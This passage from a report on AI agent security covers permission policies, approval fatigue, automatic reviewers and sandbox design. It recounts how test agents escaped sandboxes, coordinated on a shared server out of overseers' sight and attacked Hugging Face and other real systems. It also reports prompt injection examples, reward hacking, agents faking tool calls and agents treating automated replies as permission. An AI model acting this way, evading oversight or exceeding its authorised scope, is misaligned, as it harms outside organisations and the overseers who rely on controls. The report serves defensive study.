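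An injection could also manipulate that model, so an ordinary program compares each proposed policy with the current one. If C(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if C(P′) ⊆ C(P). An expansion needs approval, either from a person or under a setting the deployer has chosen in advance. Without approval, the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. This guarantee holds only if a change that removes one permission and adds another also counts as an expansion.

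In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be sent through the messaging service Slack, which requires new permissions and therefore approval. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the model that updates the policy follows this instruction and proposes permission to send email, the comparison identifies an expansion of permissions, and the approver can refuse.

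The evaluation used two benchmarks that test agents on ordinary tasks while attackers try to divert them. The attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained as useful as before, and on AgentDojo only 6 per cent of policy updates needed approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises three objections to Progent: the guarantees are only as good as the rules, the checks do not cover attacks on the agent's written answers, and hostile tool results could lead an update to loosen the policy. Requiring approval for every expansion of permissions prevents an update from silently loosening the policy, but the approver then has to recognise an attack. In the example, Alice's legitimate request and the outsider's injection both arrived by email.

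### Tracking where a value came from

Information-flow tracking labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps the label attached as the agent uses the data. Rules can then depend on an argument's origin as well as its value. Christodorescu and colleagues classified 11 real attacks on agents by the security principle they violated, and most involved an unsafe flow of information.

CaMeL, one of the designs they discuss, has the agent write a program for the whole task, which other software can analyse before and during its execution. For an invoice, the program might be:

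```
invoice  = extract(email, [sender, amount, due_date])
supplier = supplier_list.find(invoice.sender)
pay(supplier.account, invoice.amount)
```

If the agent writes these lines before it reads the email, the email can only supply values for the three fields, not add a fourth line. The amount is labelled "supplier's email" and the account number "firm's list", so the firm can require every account number to come from its list.

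Labelling the account number is not simple, because the sender's address in the email determined which entry the program looked up, so the email influenced the number too. A rule that disqualifies any value influenced by an email would block every payment, but a rule that ignores this kind of influence would let a forged sender's address direct a payment to a different approved supplier. The firm has to decide explicitly that a lookup in its own list is acceptable, and perhaps also require that the invoice match an order.

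The method also works poorly for tasks that depend on what the agent reads. Nobody can write the full program for "do what Alice's email asks" before opening the email. Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents often have good reasons to follow text they find during a task. Tool documentation, for example, is useful only if it changes the agent's behaviour. An inflated amount also passes the check, because the amount is supposed to come from the invoice.

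### Credentials that shrink when an agent passes them on

Checks in the harness can't stop an agent from using a key that works outside it, as the PocketOS agent did. A key with narrower permissions limits the damage even outside the harness. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that issue keys for a single task or operation, and some in which an intermediary holds the real credentials, so the agent never has a reusable key.

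Delegation makes narrow keys more important. Suppose the invoice agent asks a second agent to handle foreign suppliers. It should be able to pass on part of its authority, and the second agent should not be able to turn that part back into the whole. CAPMAS, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, uses tokens called Macaroons, which allow this through a chain of calculations:

t₀ = H(k, id), and tᵢ = H(tᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

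Here k is a secret key known only to the service that issues the token, id identifies the token, and cᵢ is the i-th condition, such as "payments only" or "at most €1,840". H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone who holds the latest value tᵢ can add a condition by computing tᵢ₊₁. The recipient would need the previous value, tᵢ₋₁, to remove the last condition, and the sender does not share it. When someone presents the token, the service recalculates the chain from k and checks every condition.

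The cryptography prevents an agent from adding permissions to its key, but it does not determine which permissions the key should have. In some of these systems, a model selects them by comparing the available permissions with the task description, and a poor selection produces a secure key that permits too much. The bank must also be able to check the conditions attached to the key. Otherwise, the firm still depends on the harness to restrict a general payment key.

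Access keys with narrow permissions also need an expiry date. A second agent may keep working after the first has changed its plan, so the firm needs a way to cancel the second agent's authority.

### Checks on sequences of calls

Two permitted calls can have an effect that neither has alone. An agent may be allowed to read a competitor's price list and to email the paper supplier, but it should not send the supplier anything from that list. If the invoice agent can also update the supplier list, it can enter a new account number and then make a payment that satisfies every rule in the table above.

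A monitor that keeps a record of earlier calls can block such combinations. The firm might forbid any payment to a supplier within three days of a change in that supplier's bank details. Zhou and Zhang describe several ways to express such rules. SEAgent searches for forbidden patterns in a graph of an agent's interactions, VIGIL checks the order of events and how values move between them, and Bounded Agents keeps a history and a budget for each session.

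These systems can enforce a rule only on events they observe. If the agent can run its own scripts, it may use one script to read the price list and send it, which the monitor records as a single call. Preventing this requires controlling the computing environment as well as tool calls. Bounded Agents also assumes that the system decides on calls one at a time, for the same reason as the €10,000 cap.

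### Who writes the policy

An administrator knows the firm's rules but cannot foresee every task. A model can derive rules from the task, as in Progent, but tasks are often vague and the model may misread them. Users in principle know best what they want, so it matters whether they can turn their wishes into rules.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated agent through the same day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages without being asked. One group decided on every action. A second decided only on actions that a reviewing model passed to them. A third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing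 information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Share of overreach prompts that people approved | Time spent, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides on every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% | 142 s |
| A model reviews first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% | 120 s |
| Users write standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% | 129 s |

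The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. Even so, they felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

Some of the difference in approval rates may come from selection, because cautious people who chose "never" did not see the corresponding prompts. But selection can't explain why the group blocked less overreach overall, since that figure includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. People may have felt they had dealt with a risk by writing a rule about it, though the study did not test this.

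The result needs some caution. Yan assigned participants at random at first but later recruited extra people only for the group with standing rules. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between this group and the group that decided on every action remained statistically reliable, but the difference between this group and the group with the model's review did not. The study involved no real money or messages. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since 88 per cent of those who decided on every action let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome.

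In practice, programmers tend to make the opposite choice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed a program such as Python, which can run almost anything. Yan's participants postponed the decision and many programmers gave it up, so neither group set a useful limit.

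Plain-language rules also have to be matched to the specific tools they cover. In a separate test, Yan had a model label tools by category of consequence. A "never" rule based on these labels failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools in the forbidden category.

It would be sensible for the administrator to set firm limits, such as the supplier list and the daily cap, which would be narrowed further to suit each task. Users would then decide only on exceptions. They also need a way to change permissions they have already given. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 research papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents, found that most of the commercial products let users edit or revoke permissions, while few of the research systems did.

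### One wrong request in 200

Asking a person for approval is an old safeguard. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access. The rule creates an opportunity for human judgment. The harness, the software that runs the agent, has to enforce this pause because the agent may ignore an instruction to wait. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

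Suppose the invoice firm holds every payment until the bookkeeper approves it. If two of the 400 monthly payments are wrong, she can approve everything without reading it and still be right 99.5 per cent of the time. Checking carefully, at half a minute per request, would take her three hours and 20 minutes a month, nearly all of it spent on correct payments.

People approve most requests from agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code, and a later Anthropic post, from August 2026, gives a figure of 97 per cent. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer at the invoice firm would approve 99.5 per cent of requests.

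In an experiment described in the August post, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. People usually call this decline approval fatigue, though most testers missed the command even early in a session.

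The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was comparing them with a product it sells, so the exact rate may not apply elsewhere. Still, it suggests that the earlier calculation for the 24-hour hold was optimistic. If the bookkeeper catches 13.6 per cent of wrong payments rather than 80 per cent, the firm's expected loss is €960 × (1 − 0.136), or about €829 a month instead of €192.

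Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks wrong. Relying on interruption can work for a long programming task, where the user can inspect and reverse most changes, but not for a bank transfer that finishes before anyone can intervene.

### Automatic reviewers

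Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a model that reviews the agent's actions. It became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Ordinary rules first let through harmless actions, such as reading a file. The model then checks the rest quickly, leaning towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it flags. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user goes back to making the decisions.

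The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It removes the results because they may contain prompt injections. The drawback is that the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up a value or invented it.

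In Anthropic's tests, the full procedure blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls that should have gone ahead. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that exceeded an agent's instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

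The reviewer did much better than the paid testers on the planted commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, also attacked the reviewer with synthetic examples. After improvements, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent across those Apollo had shared and a separate set Apollo had kept back.

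Evidence from real sessions points in the same direction, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do different work. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems, and it conceded in an earlier post that replacing a truly careful human reviewer with auto mode is arguably a step backwards.

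If the invoice firm had a reviewer with the error rates from the earlier post, it would flag about 1.7 of the two wrong payments each month and about 1.6 of the 398 correct ones. The bookkeeper would then see three or four requests a month, about half of them wrong, so each would be worth reading. This estimate is optimistic because Anthropic measured these rates on programming, and a reviewer that never sees the supplier's email can't notice an inflated amount.

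Showing people fewer prompts does not prevent overreach if they approve it anyway. In one group in Yan's study, a model reviewed the actions first. It referred ten of the 18 actions to participants, including all seven cases of overreach, which were actions nobody had asked for. Participants still approved 46 per cent of the overreach. The prompts described each action neutrally.

### What an approver has to see

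The bookkeeper can't judge a payment from a request to "use the payment tool". She needs to see the payee, the account number and the amount, taken from the call that the harness will execute rather than from the agent's description of it. Her approval must apply only to that call. In SUDP, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, the user approves a standardised description of an operation, and a separate program that holds the credentials carries out only the operation that matches it.

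Those facts are not enough, because people approved a great deal of overreach even when Yan's prompts named the data, the recipient or the amount. For a €6,000 payment, the harness could also show the bookkeeper where each value came from, whether the account number has changed since the last payment, and which of the firm's rules sent the request to her. It should also show the invoice next to the order and the delivery note. The agent's argument for paying may be useful, but she should see it after the evidence, for the same reason that Anthropic hides the agent's arguments from the automatic reviewer.

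An approver also has to know what the original task was, because she judges both whether an act is harmful and whether anyone asked for it. A prompt to approve a $12 travel insurance policy looks harmless, and she can tell that the agent added the policy only by comparing the prompt with the original request. Showing that request beside the proposed act would make the comparison easier.

People seem to engage more with a whole plan than with single steps. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Some of those rejections are surely about quality rather than safety. Still, the bookkeeper might do better with one weekly list of payments, with new accounts, unusual amounts and missing orders at the top, than with 100 separate prompts. The harness would then allow only the payments on the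 approved list.

Refusal has to be a practical option. If saying no stops all the week's payments, the bookkeeper will approve most of them and may be blamed if one goes wrong. The harness should let her reject one payment, ask for a missing document, or leave a request until tomorrow without holding up the others.

An approval should also expire if the action changes before it is carried out. If the supplier's bank details change after the bookkeeper approves a payment but before the bank makes it, her approval was for a different payment, and the harness has to get her approval again.

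## Sandboxes and what they contain

Rules and approvals work on requests whose effects the harness can recognise, such as payments. But some of the invoice firm's suppliers might send scanned tables that the agent cannot read directly, so the firm gives it a tool for writing and running short programs to extract the figures. A request to run a program does not show whether the program will only read the invoice or also delete the firm's records, and nobody could write a rule for every possibility.

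A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's effects inside it. It limits what any operation can reach, including operations nobody foresaw, whereas a permission allows or blocks a particular operation. If the agent's programs run in a sandbox that holds only copies of this week's invoices, a program that deletes every file it finds destroys only the copies.

The sandbox does not make the payments safer. The payment tool has to work outside it, and a program can misread €1,840 as €1,940 without leaving the sandbox. The firm still needs the supplier list and the daily cap.

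### Files, processes, network and credentials

A sandbox usually combines several layers, and each one protects the firm only if certain assumptions hold.

| Layer | What it does at the invoice firm | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Gives the program copies of the invoices and hides the rest of the disk | The copied files don't include anything that opens other systems, such as a forgotten password |
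| Processes | Stops the program from controlling other software on the computer | The software that separates them has no exploitable flaw |
| Network | Blocks all connections except those to approved services | Nobody can use an approved service to reach an unapproved one |
| Credentials | Keeps the bank key in the harness, which adds it only to payments that pass the checks | The program cannot find another working key elsewhere |

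For the process layer, operators mostly choose between containers and virtual machines. A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the computer it runs on, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape the container. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to get past the software that runs the virtual machine.

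Several layers protect much better than one if they fail independently. If an attack has a 5 per cent chance of getting through each of two barriers, it has a 0.25 per cent chance of getting through both. But if both barriers allow traffic to the same server, an attacker can get past both by exploiting a flaw in that server.

### Why a sandbox has openings

To be useful to the firm, a sandbox needs openings that let invoices in and figures out. Agents that write software need more openings, because they often have to install packages (ready-made pieces of code).

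OpenAI says it gave agents in its research sandboxes access to Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog, which OpenAI ran inside its own network. The server could fetch packages from the internet for the agents, so the sandboxes did not need a direct connection. Some sandboxes could also read web pages through a controlled cache.

An agent that gains control of such a server can use the server's internet connection. Only the server's checks then separate the agent from the internet, so the server is as much a part of the boundary as the sandbox. Sharing a server also links sandboxes, because one agent may be able to read what another has written there. If the invoice firm's sandbox can reach a document-conversion service that other companies use, the firm relies on that service to keep its customers' data separate.

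Every additional service that a sandbox can reach adds risk. If it can reach five services and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 9.6 per cent.

### Flaws, wrong settings and misused channels

A sandbox can fail because the software that enforces it has a flaw. A program can then do something the sandbox should prevent, even if the operator has set everything up as intended. The software's maker can repair the flaw once somebody finds it, but the operator can't fix it before then.

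A sandbox with working software still fails if someone misconfigures it, for example by leaving a connection open or attaching the wrong network. Operators can catch many of these mistakes by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before they start an agent.

An agent can also use a permitted channel for a purpose the operator did not intend. The emailed attack on Microsoft's Copilot described earlier made the assistant send out data it already had access to. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) lists this attack as EchoLeak. The operator has to narrow the channel, watch how agents use it, or do without it, because repairing the barrier does not stop this kind of misuse.

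### What OpenAI was testing in July 2026

All of these failures except a wrong setting played a part when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can discover and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs such tests before it releases a model, to decide what safeguards the model needs.

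To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. The agents also ran without the automatic reviewer and standing instructions that customers' agents have. This left the sandbox and the staff who monitored the network as the main protection for outsiders. In a later test, the production instructions and harness made such break-ins far rarer.

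Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI did not plan to release it. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company already sold in a version with more safeguards.

Many of the tasks may have had no solution, since no model had ever solved 198 of them (22 per cent). Agents that could not solve a task in the intended way looked for other ways.

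### The warnings of May and June

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, which it could not reach. It tried and failed to get them through the package server, leaving a file there. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking others to upload a file it needed. The next day more agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the server, so they could use it as a message board without exploiting a flaw.

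By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to help them exploit a flaw in the server and reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed the board and the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used a different flaw to become administrators of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who investigated traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network, but they advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The alert may have seemed less serious because a test of hacking skill produces traffic that looks like hacking.

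A week later, on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the server. Responders then found that agents had taken control of it, and they took it offline. They closed the flaw, removed the shared credentials from new runs and informed JFrog. But the incident response leaders still did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and early on 8 July agents reached the internet again, less than two days after the rebuilt server went into service.

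Stopping the run on 27 June might therefore not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI interrupted its tests in early July and repaired the flaw it had found, but it kept a server that every sandbox could reach and that could contact the internet. By the evening of 8 July, the agents had a new message board, which required only the access they needed to install software. OpenAI removed the server from the research environment after it discovered the break-in. If it had done so after the June alert, the agents would have lost both the place where they exchanged messages and their main way out of the sandboxes two weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

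The delay also affected the research model, because part of its training happened while the message board and the internet access were available. OpenAI later found that agents in training had sometimes earned rewards after using tools or connections they were not supposed to use. This behaviour became more common during one training run. If a training sandbox has a hole, a model can learn to look for holes elsewhere.

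### The intrusion of 11–13 July

On 9 July an agent gained control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then bypassed them and got out through the package server, which was a shared service.

The next day an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. OpenAI could keep its own keys out of the sandbox, but it could not control keys that other people had exposed.

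Early on 11 July, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to obtain internal credentials from its servers. That afternoon they began running their own commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production servers, seen a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used other companies' services, including a computing environment rented by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. The customer's application was vulnerable, but the agents did not break through Modal's own isolation.

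Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, without knowing which model was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but the company had not yet finished checking whether the attack affected customers' data.

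*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions from the attack between 9 and 13 July. When Hugging Face investigated, it first tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack.

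### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving its package server. Over the next few hours, agents in another ExploitGym run read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and escaped from a container through a known flaw in the operating system. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

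On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

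### Why about 700 agents joined the attack

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers estimated that 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the internal research model.

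Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They did not simply submit them, because they expected a scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the agents did not know this and broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked.

OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but the two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so at least 86 showed both. A model assigned these labels, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check them closely.

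Agents often wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised work only on the target server. Another reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. At least one agent refused to take part. These findings come from scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they don't show what share of the 700 agents recognised the problem. A scan of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person to what other agents were doing, and none that tried. Operators who run many agents side by side therefore shouldn't count on one to report another.

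The investigation had other limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Agents had falsified tool calls in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, though the researchers saw only small tests of the technique. OpenAI chose the period under study and could remove confidential information from the published report. Its safeguards and its response to the incident were outside the scope. The counts of agents and messages are much more reliable than the conclusions about motives, because the researchers had nearly all of the message board.

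### Test breaches at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day, and by the next day had identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype. They behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real.

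According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the cause was a wrong setting in a test environment run by another company. The models had internet access they should not have had. As at OpenAI, the testers had deliberately turned off the safeguards against hacking.

Lowenstein, a law firm, counts six affected runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The review covered every run in which a model could have got online, whether or not it did, so this rate does not measure how readily a model attacks a real system it can reach. The number of complaints would have been an even worse guide. Anthropic at first managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

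On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so no barrier failed.

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. These disclosures show that more than one laboratory had the problem, but not how common it is, because they come only from companies that looked for such incidents and published what they found.

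### What the companies changed

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and began replacing its credentials. The attack had taken place over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Anthropic told Axios that it had paused training in some environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It resumed its internal cybersecurity tests after a short pause, but at the end of August it had given no date for resuming the external ones, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking task with no legitimate solution.

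OpenAI shut down the research model and removed the package server from its research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and another around the wider group of computers. It is also extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI says the current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that judgement already knowing the details of the attack.

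Under OpenAI's new procedure, monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm that the alert is false within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. In August, OpenAI was still building a system to stop tests automatically when nobody responds. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that the new tools trigger an automatic pause if staff cannot resolve an alert in time.

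If the 30-minute limit had applied to the alert of 19 July, OpenAI would have paused the tests at about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The limit would also have changed the decision of 27 June. Staff had confirmed that day that agents were misusing the package server, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false, and the procedure would have required them to pause the run.

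OpenAI's report does not include the exact prompt it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). However, Wijk and colleagues established that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified flaw in its target. They did not assess OpenAI's new controls. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company as part of an investigation into the incident, which may make more of the record public.

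## Constraining what an agent reasons and intends

Sandboxes and supplier lists don't stop an agent from misusing its authority, for example by paying an approved supplier for paper the firm sent back. Firms and developers also try to influence the model's reasoning, because the model is often the only part of the system that reads both the correspondence and the invoice.

They do this in four ways, which are easiest to tell apart by looking at how a model produces text. It writes one token, or piece of text, at a time. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

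P(y | x) = ∏ₜ P_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the text in the context, y is the output (including the chain of thought and any tool calls), and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training.

| Method | What it changes or examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The context, x | The firm tells the agent to ask the bookkeeper when a supplier's bank details have changed |
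| Training | The parameters, θ | The developer rewards the model for asking when a task is ambiguous |
| Steering | The values the model computes on the way from x to each token | A module shifts these values away from a pattern linked to salary data |
| Inspection | Part of the output, y | A second model reads the agent's plan and raises an alarm if it skips a check |

Instructions, training and steering make some outputs less likely but rarely impossible. Inspecting the text produces a judgement, which can be mistaken.

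### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction can cover cases that nobody could write as a rule on tool calls. "Don't pay for goods we have returned" works without a list of returned goods, because the model can find the return in the emails. The firm can add the sentence in a minute, and it applies from the next invoice. But the instruction is only one part of the context, and the model may give more weight to finishing the task. In July 2026, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though OpenAI's instructions limited each agent to one flaw in its target.

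After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model given a hacking task compromises systems outside the task's scope. The baseline used the short, generic instructions that OpenAI gives to research models. With the harness and instructions of a commercial product, the rate could fall to less than 1 per cent of that baseline. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and its report identifies the product as Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in one passage and as ChatGPT in another.

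A hundredfold drop is large enough to take seriously. If it holds up, how readily a model breaks into other systems depends heavily on the harness and instructions it runs with. However, OpenAI changed both together, so the result doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. Testing the product's instructions in the research harness, and the research instructions in the product's harness, would help separate the two effects. OpenAI also designed the test after the attack, when it knew which failure to look for, and reported the result itself.

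The figure is also relative to the baseline. If half of all agents compromised outside systems at baseline, one per cent of that would be one agent in 200, so a run of 1,200 agents would still contain six. In July, a single agent posted the stolen credentials where the others could find them.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. The agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI gave them internet access to download tools and turned off the developers' classifiers against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer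 to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. These figures are poor estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because most of the actions were part of one long line of activity, and later agents reused accounts left by an earlier one.

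Willison finds it entirely unsurprising that agents with internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. That setup made the attacks possible, but Mythos 5 attacked real targets much more often than Sol in the same exercise, so differences between the models probably mattered too.

OpenAI reports that the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. But AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave the open internet alone or to avoid manipulating people. It had not been clear that models still needed such instructions after alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within bounds. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

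AISI later tested the effect of the wording on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The test ran in a simulation that touched no live systems, again with the classifiers off. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then rewrote the instructions so that anything not listed was out of scope. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that the behaviour fell substantially, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. The new wording was modelled on a fail-safe default, which in software blocks every unlisted request, but in the prompt it only made such requests less likely.

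Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its chain of thought that the reply was probably automated. The agent at the invoice firm could likewise take an out-of-office message from the bookkeeper as approval if the agent, rather than the harness, decides what counts as approval.

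AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. AISI still considers it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

### Dispositions trained into the model

In reinforcement learning, a developer adjusts a language model's parameters to make outputs that earn a high reward more probable. A habit learned this way can carry over to situations that neither the developer nor the deployer foresaw. For example, if a paper supplier bills a firm for legal advice, a model that handles the firm's payments and has learned to stop when something looks odd may hold the payment, even though no rule or instruction mentions legal advice.

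OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes one attempt to train such a habit. OpenAI and Apollo Research taught two models to read and reason about written principles against deception before acting. They counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

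Training can also strengthen bad habits. In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a local copy of a social media site. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to change the time, and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in later tasks.

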